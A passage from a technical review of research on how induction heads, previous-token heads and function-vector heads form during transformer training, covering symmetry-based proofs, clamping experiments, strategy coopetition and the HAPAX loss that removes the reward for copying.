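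This transformer has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 for $D = 64$. Muşat and colleagues proved that training only ever moves them along 19 directions, whatever the size of $D$. The proof makes three assumptions:

- all weights start at zero;
- every step uses the gradient averaged over all possible sequences;
- rotating all items and labels together, or all position vectors, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

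The third assumption does most of the work. Take the part of the gradient, $G$, that describes how items should be compared with items. Rotating the data by a matrix $E$ turns $G$ into $EGE^T$. But the rotated data have the same distribution, so the average gradient must be the same, and

$$G = EGE^T \quad \text{for every rotation or reflection } E$$

If $E$ flips the sign of one coordinate, every entry of $G$ that links this coordinate to a different one changes sign, so it must be zero. If $E$ swaps two coordinates, the two corresponding diagonal entries trade places, so they must be equal. $G$ is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, and a single number describes all $D^2$ of its entries. The parts that compare positions can also contain a multiple of the matrix that swaps the two halves. Across the three weight matrices, there are 3 + 12 + 4 = 19 of these numbers. Weights that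 start at zero have this form, and each training step preserves it.

Only three of the 19 numbers became large during training, and they are the three parts of an induction head:

| Parameter | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | First layer | Makes each label attend to the item before it |
| $\beta$ | Second layer | Makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved the same item |
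| $\gamma$ | Final linear layer | Outputs the label that the second layer retrieved |

Muşat and colleagues then trained the model again with the other 16 numbers held at zero. The induction head formed in almost the same way, and slightly faster. So in this model, the induction head doesn't need any of those numbers as a scaffold to form. A language model has many more routes by which an induction head could form, so the result doesn't rule out scaffolds there.

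### Why a longer context delays the induction head

With only these three parameters left, Muşat and colleagues could also prove how long each takes to form, where "form" means reaching one half:

$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2)$$

$\Theta(N^2)$ means that for large $N$ the time lies between two fixed multiples of $N^2$. Doubling the number of pairs in a long context should therefore make the time about four times as long, and the simulations followed this quadratic growth. The proof also assumes that training follows the gradient continuously, that all input vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other, and that the model always has to label the item from the last pair. The model still can't simply learn to read the last label, because the position vectors are random.

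All three parameters start at exactly zero. The product model would never leave that point, but this transformer does, because an untrained softmax head attends evenly to every token. At the final position, $2N+1$, the correct label therefore gets $1/(2N+1)$ of the attention, or about 0.01 with 50 pairs. This default attention corresponds to the starting value in the product model.

Uniform attention gives $\gamma$ a gradient of order $1/N$, since the average of the context contains a small amount of the right label. Learning the next parameter, $\beta$, depends on the labels having retrieved their items, which they already do weakly in an untrained first layer. The last label, at position $2N$, averages over $2N$ positions, one of which holds its own item. This signal is of order $1/N$, and so is the second layer's attention to that label. The gradient for $\beta$ is therefore of order $1/N^2$,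 so learning $\beta$ is the slow step. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have been learned, $\alpha$ has a strong gradient and is learned quickly.

The parameters always form in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$, which agrees with the top-down order in the experiments by Bietti and colleagues. Hoogland and colleagues observed the reverse in a small language model, where previous-token heads formed a stage before induction heads. This is probably because previous-token attention by itself lowers the loss on ordinary text but not on the task with items and labels.

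In the theory, the matching half of the induction head starts to form before any head attends mainly to the previous token, because attention spread evenly across tokens already supplies a weak previous-token signal. This qualifies the claim that an induction head depends on a previous-token head to form, since the theory requires some previous-token signal but not a finished previous-token head.

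### Competing circuits

A model with more than two layers can build an induction circuit in several places. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extended the symmetry argument to transformers with more layers and heads, and to a broad class of tasks in which the next token depends on short blocks of earlier tokens. They then trained three-layer models with one head per layer on in-context pairs. In these models, any two of the three heads can form an induction circuit.

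To see which circuit forms, they varied how strongly the second head initially matches on the first head's output and how strongly the third initially matches on the second's.

| Circuit that wins | Previous-token head | Induction head | Starting values that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Both matching strengths large |
| 1–3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Large matching strength between layers 1 and 2 |
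| 2–3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Large matching strength between layers 2 and 3 |

The 2–3 circuit wins when its own parts start out strong. The 1–3 circuit, however, benefits from a connection it doesn't contain, and the 1–2 circuit seems to need two strong connections, only one of which it contains.

Musat and colleagues suggest that some circuits help each other and others interfere with each other. The 1–2 and 1–3 circuits both use the first head as their previous-token head, so progress on one helps the other. The 2–3 circuit competes with both, because it needs the second head to attend to previous tokens and the third head to match on the second. A strong start for the 2–3 circuit can therefore help the 1–2 circuit by holding back the 1–3 circuit. The boundaries in their map of starting values support this account, because they are sharp between the 2–3 circuit and each of the others but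 not between the 1–2 and 1–3 circuits. The account is an interpretation of simulations and has not been proved.

Here the task makes it likely that some pair of heads will form the circuit, and the starting weights determine which pair. Such a competition should put the same type of head in different locations in different training runs, as in the runs that Xu cites. If the first head were blocked throughout training, the 2–3 circuit could still form.

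Induction circuits can also compete with memorisation. In a two-layer model, the theory of Musat and colleagues leaves 28 directions, of which four grew large: the three parts of the induction head and one that recalls a token's usual partner from the weights. The memorised answer formed first. Once it is in place, the gradient for the induction head shrinks to a fraction

$$f_r + (1 - f_r) f_v$$

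of its former size. Here $f_r$ is the share of queries about rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and $f_v$ is the chance that a common token has an unusual partner in this sequence. If both are 0.1, the fraction is 0.19, and the induction head learns from less than a fifth of the original gradient. The formula is exact only when memorisation is complete and the vocabulary is very large.

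The general theory assumes that associated pairs of tokens are interchangeable, blocks appear at random positions, and rare tokens get new embeddings in every sequence. It also assumes that the embeddings are orthonormal and that each head writes to its own fixed part of the residual stream. Musat and colleagues proved that weights which start in the low-dimensional space stay there if training uses the average gradient. They observed but did not prove that randomly initialised weights also move towards this space.

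### Abruptness from a single head

Sudden changes may also have sources other than interaction between parts. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer network whose only task was to output the previous token at every position. This ability is only the first half of an induction circuit, so no other attention layer has to form before it becomes useful, but it still appeared abruptly.

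The theory is Bayesian, like the one behind the local learning coefficient. It compares how probable even attention and attention to the previous token are, given $P$ training sequences. In the main example, even attention is more probable up to about 300 sequences. Beyond that, the previous-token pattern is more probable, and the loss drops abruptly. Both patterns are local optima around that point, so the favoured solution jumps from one to the other instead of changing gradually. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. With linear attention, which uses the scores directly instead of passing them through a softmax, the previous-token pattern appeared gradually. Training with Adam confirmed the transition.

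Lavie and colleagues also point out that a formula for how long something takes, such as $\Theta(N^2)$, can't distinguish a true transition of this kind from a smooth but rapid change. Their own theory describes only which solution a given amount of data favours, not the path that training takes to it. It also uses the previous token as the correct answer, which language modelling never does, and it assumes independent random tokens and the limit of very large networks and long sequences.

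The softmax can contribute to abruptness in a two-layer circuit too. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers (2026)* reduces a model to two parameters, one for the strength of previous-token attention and one for the strength of matching. If $\delta$ is the extra score that a head gives to the previous token, its attention to that token from position $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{i + e^{\delta} - 1}$$

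At position 100, the attention is 1% for $\delta = 0$, 7% for $\delta = 2$, 60% for $\delta = 5$ and 97% for $\delta = 8$. A steady increase in the score therefore produces a much less steady increase in attention. The resulting loss landscape has a flat region where both parameters are small, then a steep cliff, then another flat region. This assumes that the other weights adjust almost instantly to the two parameters.

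A plateau followed by a drop could come from parts that multiply each other, from the softmax within a single head, from a simpler solution that delays a better one, or from a mixture of these. The shape of a loss curve isn't enough to tell which. But only the product model predicts that if every part but one is already in place, the last part should form smoothly and without a plateau.

### No comparable theory for successor and name-mover heads

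These results all concern induction heads or the previous-token heads that feed them, and none derives how successor heads or name-mover heads form. Musat and colleagues list indirect object identification among the tasks that fit their framework, but they analyse only how induction circuits form.

The proofs would be hard to extend to successor heads because they rely on symmetry. An induction head treats all tokens alike, so relabelling the vocabulary doesn't change its task. A successor head has to map "second" to "third". In the series from "first" to "tenth", the only relabelling that preserves the order leaves every word where it is, so symmetry puts almost no constraint on the weights. Successor heads also read the output of the first MLP, which the proofs leave out. Gould and colleagues saw no consistent phase change in successor scores. This may be because successor heads depend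 less on other parts forming at the same time, but nobody has derived this.

The product model is a plausible analogy for name-movers. A name-mover completes the sentence about John and Mary correctly only if S-inhibition heads steer it, and those heads have little effect on the answer unless some head copies names. But an unsteered name-mover still helps the model predict that *some* name from the context comes next, so its gradient wouldn't vanish as it does in the product model. Whether the two types of head slow each other's learning early in training is an open question.

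## Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

To find out what a head needs in order to form, researchers can supply part of its circuit from the first step of training. This changes the gradients for the remaining parts, which may then form sooner, later or not at all.

Supplying the same part only when testing a checkpoint is a different experiment from supplying it throughout training. In the product model with three factors $a$, $b$ and $c$ that all start at 0.01, normal training raises $a$ to only about 0.02 by time 50. Setting $b$ and $c$ to 1 in that checkpoint gives an output of about 0.02. If $b$ and $c$ are fixed at 1 from the start of training, $a$ passes one half before time 1. The checkpoint test measures how much $a$ grew while the other factors were small, whereas the altered training run measures how fast $a$ grows when they are fixed at 1.

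Singh and colleagues saw the same difference in a transformer. When they gave each checkpoint of a normal run perfect second-layer attention, the remaining loss still fell abruptly over training, but it fell smoothly when they trained a model with that attention in place throughout.

### Giving every head the previous token's key

In the smeared-key models of Olsson and colleagues, which mix each key with the one before it, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

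$$\sigma(\alpha^h)\; q_i \cdot k_j \;+\; \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right) q_i \cdot k_{j-1}$$

Suppose the mixing weight $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is 0.1, and a query and a key have a score of 4 if they come from the same token and 0 otherwise. In the sequence "D A B C A", the last A gives B a score of 3.6, because A came before B. Both As get 0.4, and C and D get 0. After the softmax, B receives 88% of the attention. Because the values aren't mixed, the head copies B, so a single layer can do induction.

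With smeared keys, the phase change came earlier in the two-layer model and also occurred in the one-layer model. Olsson and colleagues think these results fit better with induction heads being the main cause of the rise in token-loss difference than with their being one of several major causes. If there were several, part of the rise should still have happened at the usual time.

The one-layer result also shows that induction can form without a separate previous-token head, as long as the model gets the previous-token information in some other way.

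Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They trained each model only once, and suggest larger models may also use other mechanisms.

### A task small enough to train many times

Singh and colleagues wanted to supply more specific parts of the circuit, so they used clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training while gradients adjust the rest of the model. They applied it to the two-layer model that reads two labelled characters and then must label one of them again.

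The standard version has 50 characters, with one image of each, and five labels. This allows 78,400 different training sequences. The model first learns to divide its probability equally between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy and a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The loss plateaus there, then drops suddenly to almost zero as induction heads form. The trained model also handles new characters and new pairs of labels, so it hasn't just memorised the training sequences. A standard run of a million sequences took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

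Singh and colleagues divided the induction circuit into five steps. In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", where the answer is 0, they are:

| Step | What the circuit does |
|---|---|
| 1 | At each label, a first-layer head attends to the character before it |
| 2 | The head writes that character into the residual stream at the label |
| 3 | A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right directions of the stream |
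| 4 | The query from the last A matches the key at label 0 |
| 5 | The head turns the value at that position into a prediction of 0 |

The match operation consists of steps 1, 2 and 4, plus the query and key part of step 3. The copy operation consists of step 5 and the value part of step 3.

Singh and colleagues tried supplying part of the circuit by inserting a trained first layer from another run. The model learned much faster when that run had the same starting weights than when the layer came from either of two other runs. All three first layers had working previous-token heads, but the heads probably wrote to different directions of the residual stream, which the second layer then had to learn to read. Because the result of fixing weights depends on how well the two layers happen to fit together, the researchers set activations instead.

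### What each clamp changed

For these experiments, they used the circuit through Head 3, the second-layer head that becomes the strongest induction head in normal training.

| Steps supplied | Steps left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Similar plateau and drop |
| 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | Much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 |
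| Match operation | Values in 3, and 5 | Smooth exponential fall |
| Copy operation | 1, 2, queries and keys in 3, and 4 | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| 1, 2 and the copy operation | Queries and keys in 3, and 4 | Closer to an exponential fall |

These "iterations" are probably sequences rather than training steps, because a million sequences in batches of 32 make only about 31,000 steps.

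Singh and colleagues supplied step 1 by forcing one first-layer head to put all its attention on the previous token. This hardly changed the loss curve, perhaps because the sequences are short. An untrained head attends about evenly to every token so far, so it already puts half its attention on the right character at the first label and a quarter at the second. In a text of several hundred tokens, it would put less than 1% on the previous token, so forcing it to attend there might make more difference. Forcing *all* first-layer heads to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally make copying easier to learn.

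Smeared keys may have had a clearer effect than this clamp because they supply more of the circuit. They provide the previous token's key in a form the head's queries can already match, so first-layer heads don't have to write the token and later heads don't have to find where it was written.

Supplying the whole first layer took two passes through the model. In the first pass, the second layer received "A A 0 B A" instead of "A 0 B 1 A", as if each position had already retrieved the one before it. Singh and colleagues saved the resulting attention weights and used them in a second pass on the original sequence. This also kept the retrieved character and the label from being added together in one vector, which made the task easier and may explain part of the change from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations. A sudden drop still remained, so the second layer must contain parts that depend on each other.

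The match clamp set Head 3's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else. With only copying left to learn, the plateau disappeared, as the product model predicts when one factor is already supplied. The copy clamp left only matching to learn by using Head 3's attention scores for the two labels directly as the model's logits. A short plateau remained, so matching has at least two parts.

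### Three subcircuits and what delays them

Singh and colleagues concluded that three interacting subcircuits mainly determine the phase change:

- Subcircuit A, in the first layer, attends to the previous token and copies it forward (steps 1 and 2).
- Subcircuit B matches the second-layer head's query to the right key (the query and key part of step 3, and step 4).
- Subcircuit C copies the label to the output (the value part of step 3, and step 5).

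Earlier accounts focused on A and B and treated copying (C) as easy. The evidence that C is a separate part is strong, because the model learns C smoothly when A and B are clamped, but training still plateaus when only C is clamped. The evidence for A is less direct, because no run clamped both B and C and left only A to learn.

The division also helps to explain why adding more characters or more labels to the data delayed the phase change. When the other two subcircuits were supplied, more characters slowed matching but not copying, and more labels slowed copying but not matching. This makes sense if telling more characters apart requires more precise matching, and producing more labels requires more precise copying.

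The number of labels could hardly have affected the run in which Singh and colleagues supplied A and C, because Head 3 had only to compare characters and the clamp excluded every label that wasn't in the sequence. The clamps didn't guarantee that more characters would slow matching or that more labels would slow copying, so those two effects are more informative.

Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay the formation of induction heads in language models by making copying harder. In ordinary text, the same tokens serve as both "characters" and "labels", so a larger vocabulary could also slow matching.

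### Training with only one second-layer head

Singh and colleagues removed heads from the finished model and found that one second-layer head could do the task almost alone. To find out whether the other seven had helped it learn, they trained the model eight more times from the same starting weights, each time with a different second-layer head active and the rest switched off throughout.

All eight models reached nearly perfect accuracy, but their phase changes came later than in the full model, even for Head 3 alone, which learned fastest. So no particular second-layer head is necessary for the ability to form, but having several makes it form sooner.

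Head 3 is also the first to become an induction head in the full model, which suggests that the head that reduces the loss fastest becomes the strongest. The order of the other heads fits this explanation less well, since Head 1 emerges second in the full model but is the third slowest when trained alone. Training alongside Head 3 may speed it up. Training Head 3 with any one of the other heads brought the loss curve close to that of the full model.

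Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence that later heads specialise in correcting the mistakes of earlier ones. The sequences that Head 3 got wrong tended to be harder for the other heads too. But Head 3 made relatively more copying mistakes on two of the five labels, where Heads 1 and 5 made almost none.

### Strategy coopetition

In the experiments above, the model can solve the task only by copying from the context. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied what happens when a second strategy also works. They used 12,800 characters, each with 20 images and one permanent label. The context always contains another image of the character to be labelled, along with its label. The model can find this image and copy its label, which is the induction strategy. It can also learn which label belongs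 to each character and pick that label from the two in the context. Singh and colleagues call this second strategy "context-constrained in-weights learning", shortened here to "recall".

Swapping the two labels in a test sequence shows which strategy the model relies on more, because induction then gives the swapped label and recall gives the permanent one. Induction appeared first and dominated early in training. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million sequences, after which recall dominated.

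The second-layer heads changed little during this transition. When Singh and colleagues inserted the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved almost exactly as before at every point after the initial plateau. The change was in the first layer, where heads at the label positions switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe these heads began translating each label into the character it usually belongs to, though they couldn't verify this directly. The second layer could then keep matching characters, but it would compare the new image with a remembered character instead of the one in the context.

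#### How the strategies help each other

Two strategies that share a second layer can help each other form. On sequences with random labels, where only induction works, a model trained from scratch got stuck on a long plateau. When Singh and colleagues fixed the second layer and the unembedding at their final values from the run in which recall had taken over, induction formed quickly. This also partly fills the gap in the evidence for subcircuit A, because the fixed weights already do the matching and copying, so only the first layer and the embeddings have to be trained.

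The fixed weights came from a model that had used induction earlier, which might explain why they suited induction. In a stricter test, the weights came from a model trained only on sequences that recall can solve. Induction still formed with second layers taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training, but not with those taken earlier or later. The ones taken earlier had probably learned too little, and the ones taken later may have become too specialised for recall.

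These results explain why induction emerged more easily in the original run when recall was also possible than when induction was the only solution. Both strategies trained the second layer, which induction needed.

#### How they displace each other

Recall and induction compete in the first layer, where a head can't put all its attention on both the previous token and the current one. When Singh and colleagues switched a model that had fully learned recall to data that allowed both strategies, it never developed induction. A model they switched earlier developed induction temporarily.

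They reproduced this mixture of cooperation and competition by extending the product model:

$$L = \left(\|a^*b^*c^* - abc\|^2 + \mu\right)\|d^*b^*c^* - dbc\|^2 + \alpha\|ad\|^2$$

Here the letters are vectors, their products are tensor products, and the starred vectors are the targets. Induction uses $a$, $b$ and $c$, while recall uses $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared vectors $b$ and $c$ represent the second layer. The last term penalises having both first-layer parts, $a$ and $d$, at once, and $\mu$ is a permanent disadvantage for induction. $d$ learns more slowly than $a$ because it has more components. In most simulations, induction appeared and then faded as $d$ grew, but it stayed when $\mu = 0$.

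This model has cooperation and competition built in, so reproducing the pattern is only modest evidence that transformers work this way. But the model also correctly predicted that induction would persist if one of its disadvantages were removed, which is that the image in the context differs from the one the transformer has to label. When Singh and colleagues made the two images identical, induction persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs.

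#### A head can be essential without having been necessary

Two further runs tested directly whether some mechanisms depend on others to form. In the first, Singh and colleagues prevented every first-layer head from attending to the previous token throughout training. Induction never emerged, while recall developed much as usual. In this model, induction therefore needs some head to attend to the previous token, and recall doesn't need induction to form first, even though induction normally appears earlier. This doesn't refute Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture that induction heads are precursors of function-vector heads, but it is a clear case of a later mechanism forming without the one that usually precedes it.

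In the original run, first-layer Heads 1, 4 and 7 supplied the previous-token signal, and removing them from checkpoints when induction was near its peak reduced it to chance. For the second run, Singh and colleagues trained the model again from the same starting weights with these three heads switched off throughout. Induction still emerged, only slightly later.

The trained model thus depended completely on three heads, even though it could have learned induction without them. Together, the two runs support the claim that this type of head matters for the formation of induction, but not that these individual heads do.

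### How far the results apply

A clamp supplies a perfect part from the first step, which normal training never does. Singh and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving one second-layer head imperfect attention, for example 0.7 on the right label and 0.3 on the wrong one. As they made the pattern less accurate, the smooth fall first slowed, then turned back into a plateau followed by a sudden drop. The result for copying therefore requires matching that is good from the beginning, though not necessarily perfect.

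Clamping can also make a model quickly learn a circuit that it wouldn't learn in ordinary training. When Singh and colleagues fixed the head's attention on the *wrong* label, the loss again fell smoothly, because the model learned to promote both labels and subtract the one that the head attended to. They did not see this circuit emerge in ordinary training with more than two labels.

The three subcircuits may depend on each other more in this task than in a language model. The model here is trained only on its final answer, so a previous-token head has little use outside the induction circuit. In ordinary text, previous-token heads are useful on their own and can form first, so the clamp that supplies the first layer may be the one that most resembles language-model training. If so, we would still expect a sudden drop in loss, caused by matching and copying.

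Attention also appears to be the slow part in other synthetic tasks. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer model to add neighbouring numbers. Multiplying its attention to the right positions by 10 during training shortened the plateau, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. The plateau disappeared when the final embeddings and the query and key weights were in place from the start, but not when the finished MLP was supplied instead. This agrees with the results of clamping Head 3, where supplying the match removed the plateau and supplying the copying only shortened it.

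Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence from language models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They first used a synthetic task in which each output depends on three of 16 input bits. A model learned this task smoothly and almost immediately when they added the correct pattern to its attention scores during training. They also tested Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on prompts including indirect object identification. For each prompt, they took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that answered correctly and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Inserting the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance.

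The Pythia result suggests that the rest of the model was nearly ready to use the right attention patterns. But the weights stayed fixed, and Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models would have learned the task sooner if trained with those patterns in place.

Singh and colleagues estimate that a step of clamped training takes about three times as much compute as a step of a checkpoint test, because it also requires computing gradients. Clamped training could still use less compute overall if the isolated parts learn quickly. Researchers could next try it on a small model trained on sentences like the one about John and Mary, holding one head's attention on the correct name throughout training to see whether the head learns to copy names earlier than usual. If it did, the wait for S-inhibition heads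 would be a likely cause of the normal delay.

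## Changing the training data or the loss

Clamping fixes activations inside the network. Researchers can also change training without modifying the network, by altering the text or leaving some predictions out of the loss. This has already worked in language models with a billion or more parameters. It can also produce a language model that never develops many strong induction heads, which Yin and Steinhardt lacked when they conjectured that induction heads are precursors of function-vector heads.

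### Why suppressing the heads directly failed

Şahin and colleagues first tried to prevent induction by adding a penalty to the loss that grew with the attention heads' average prefix-matching score. When they measured this score on separate sequences of repeated random tokens, the model learned to avoid prefix matching on those sequences but still did it on ordinary text. When they measured it on the training text, the scores fell on both, but the model could still copy. It had learned to read the token it needed from a neighbouring position, probably because previous-token heads write each token into the position after it.

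In a 160-million-parameter model, they instead gave new random weights to any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. The model ended up with about three times as many heads above 0.25 as a normally trained one. When they also reset the optimiser state for those heads, training stalled and all heads' scores rose.

These failures suggest that models learn some way to copy as long as copying lowers the loss. Singh and colleagues' two-layer model also developed induction without the three heads that normally supply its previous-token signal. Şahin and colleagues had to remove the reward for copying to get a language model with little induction.

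### HAPAX: a loss that doesn't reward copying

Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the loss if the pair made up of that token and the one before it has already occurred in the context. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the positions left out are

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

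In "the cat sat while the cat slept", the loss omits only the second "cat", because "the cat" has occurred before. It includes the second "the", because "while the" is new. The model still receives the omitted tokens as input, but predicting them correctly does not lower the loss.

This rule removes the reward for copying an earlier continuation and also discourages such copying. At every position that still counts toward the loss, the correct token has never followed the preceding token before, so copying is always wrong there. For example, the word "slept" stays in the loss, and an induction head would promote "sat" at that position.

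Şahin and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models with and without HAPAX, using Pythia's architecture and settings. The models read 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile in 19,900 steps, and HAPAX left out 31.7% of them. Since a model might copy badly just because it trained on fewer predictions, they also trained a control that left out the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, these were the accuracies on repeated random sequences:

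| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 93.7% |
| Random tokens left out | 93.5% |
| HAPAX | 13.3% |

The choice of tokens, not their number, therefore suppressed copying. The suppression was only partial and may have weakened as training went on. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 86% below the normal model's at step 5,000 and 66% below it at the end of training.

In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, and most of their scores rose suddenly and then declined. In the HAPAX model, only one head passed 0.8, and it took about 1,800 steps to develop.

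The HAPAX model did much worse than the normal model on tasks that require copying from the prompt. When the task was to pick the first of three listed words, it got 19% right, compared with 95% for the normal model.

### Few-shot abilities that formed anyway

Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks that they call abstractive, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of extracting it from the input. For example, the prompt might pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, and then give Egypt. Each prompt contained five examples.

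Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which no example had the same answer as the test question. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the second version under "answer excluded".

| Kind of task (number of tasks) | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
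|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character rules, such as capitalising (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

In the standard version, the HAPAX model did about as well as the normal model. It was significantly better on 13 tasks and significantly worse on nine. With the answer excluded, it was better on 26 and worse on two.

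The second result doesn't mean that HAPAX makes a model better at learning tasks from examples. Once the right answer is excluded, every answer in the prompt is wrong, so a model that tends to copy scores lower. The task of naming a musician's instrument, for example, has only four possible answers, so choosing one at random gives 25%. The normal model scored 23.9% in the standard version and 0.0% with the answer excluded, which suggests that it was mostly picking an instrument from the examples. The HAPAX model scored 1.4% and 3.5%, so neither model had really learned the task.

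Translation and the tasks on word forms and meanings give a fairer comparison, because excluding the answer hardly changed either model's score. The HAPAX model scored higher on both, though translation accuracy was too low for the difference to mean much. It scored 78% on forming the past tense, compared with 55% for the normal model. Both models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were using the examples and not just recalling facts.

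The abilities also formed at about the same time in both models. In two more pairs of runs, the normal and HAPAX models both stayed below 3% accuracy with the answer excluded until step 3,000, and then improved together. By then, the normal models' induction heads had been in place for more than a thousand steps.

These additional runs differed from the main run in random seed, hardware and numerical precision. They reproduced the difference between the heads, with eight and nine heads above 0.8 in the normal models but only one and two in the HAPAX models. A single pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results on the tasks, with 25.2% for HAPAX and 23.0% for normal training in the standard version.

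A stricter version of HAPAX also leaves out near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space before it, by treating two tokens as the same if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.3. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss and reduced copying further. Average accuracy fell to 10.9% in the standard version and 12.8% with the answer excluded, although translation improved. The lower accuracy could mean that the abilities need some of the copying that HAPAX had left intact, or that leaving out half of the tokens removed too much else that was useful. A control that omitted the same share of tokens at random would help to separate these explanations, but the random control matched only the share omitted in the milder version.

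### What remains of the precursor conjecture

Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX, and ablations confirmed that the model relied on them for abstractive tasks. These results count heavily against the strong form of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture, which would predict that function-vector heads form late, or not at all, in a model where many strong induction heads don't suddenly appear as usual. Neither that sudden appearance nor the accurate copying that comes with it seems to be necessary for function-vector heads to form.

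Function-vector heads could still need an early stage in which some heads match repeated tokens, even if those heads don't have to copy them, because HAPAX suppressed copying more thoroughly than matching. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six *lowered* the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the normal model. At positions that count towards the HAPAX loss, the right answer is never a token that has already followed the current one, so a head can lower the loss by finding such a token and suppressing it. HAPAX may therefore reward matching even while it penalises copying.

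Some of the tendency to prefix-match may also come from the starting weights. Şahin and colleagues took the output of layer 4 from the normal model at step 5,000, where that layer contains a strong previous-token head, and inserted it into the same model before any training. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that responded most also ranked among the top five at the end of normal training. The HAPAX model started from the same weights, and two of its top three heads also responded. A score of 0.122 is far below that of a working induction head, and the inserted output carried more than the identity of the previous token. Still, the overlap suggests that chance differences in the starting weights influence which heads become induction heads.

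Previous-token heads were also still present under HAPAX, perhaps because they help the model join word pieces into words. The experiment therefore can't rule out that function-vector heads and induction heads both need the previous-token signal. In the normal model, removing the top two previous-token heads brought accuracy close to zero. The same kind of removal did less damage in the HAPAX model, which seems to spread the computation over more components. So how much a trained model relies on its previous-token heads depends on what it was trained to predict.

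Şahin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and have released checkpoints, so researchers could check without new training whether the HAPAX model's function-vector heads had elevated prefix-matching scores earlier in training. If those heads never matched repeated tokens, that would be evidence against the weaker form of the conjecture too.

Suppressing an early structure can also have the opposite result. Şahin and colleagues cite work by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) on masked language models, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Attention heads in these models abruptly begin to follow grammatical relations between words. According to Şahin and colleagues, this structure proved necessary for grammatical abilities that appear later. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* also notes that Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues intervened during training, so their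 evidence is more than the fact that the structure appeared before the abilities.

The two results are compatible. A model that handles grammar presumably keeps using attention between grammatically related words, so suppressing that attention removes part of the later mechanism. By contrast, Yin and Steinhardt's ablations had already shown that trained models with more than a billion parameters hardly rely on pure induction heads for most few-shot tasks. In these two cases, a structure was necessary for an ability to form only if the finished ability used it to a significant extent. That pattern is plausible, but two cases can't establish it as a rule, and a structure that is needed during training but not afterwards would be a counterexample.

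### What the token-loss difference mostly measures

HAPAX also affects the two measures of in-context learning differently. In the additional runs, the normal model's token-loss difference rose to 0.45 nats by step 1,600 and then settled at about 0.42. The HAPAX model's difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, which means the model predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. Yet the two models learned the abstractive tasks at similar times and about equally well.

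The negative values probably result directly from discouraging copying. Repeated pairs are more common late in a text, and the HAPAX model has learned to predict something other than a repetition.

To check what the token-loss difference responds to, Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. The normal model's sudden jump disappeared. Context still helped on these texts, but the measure rose gradually and was almost the same as the HAPAX model's.

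The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed during the phase change seems to come mostly from the model learning to repeat earlier text. Nearly a third of the tokens in the training data complete a pair that has already occurred, so learning to copy can change the average loss without any other new ability. This supports the claim that induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference. But it also narrows the claim, because the token-loss difference is weak evidence of whether a model can learn a new task from examples.

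### Which training samples build an induction head

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports "direct causal evidence" for a link between induction heads and in-context learning, which seems at first to contradict HAPAX. The evidence comes from changing the training data of Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters.

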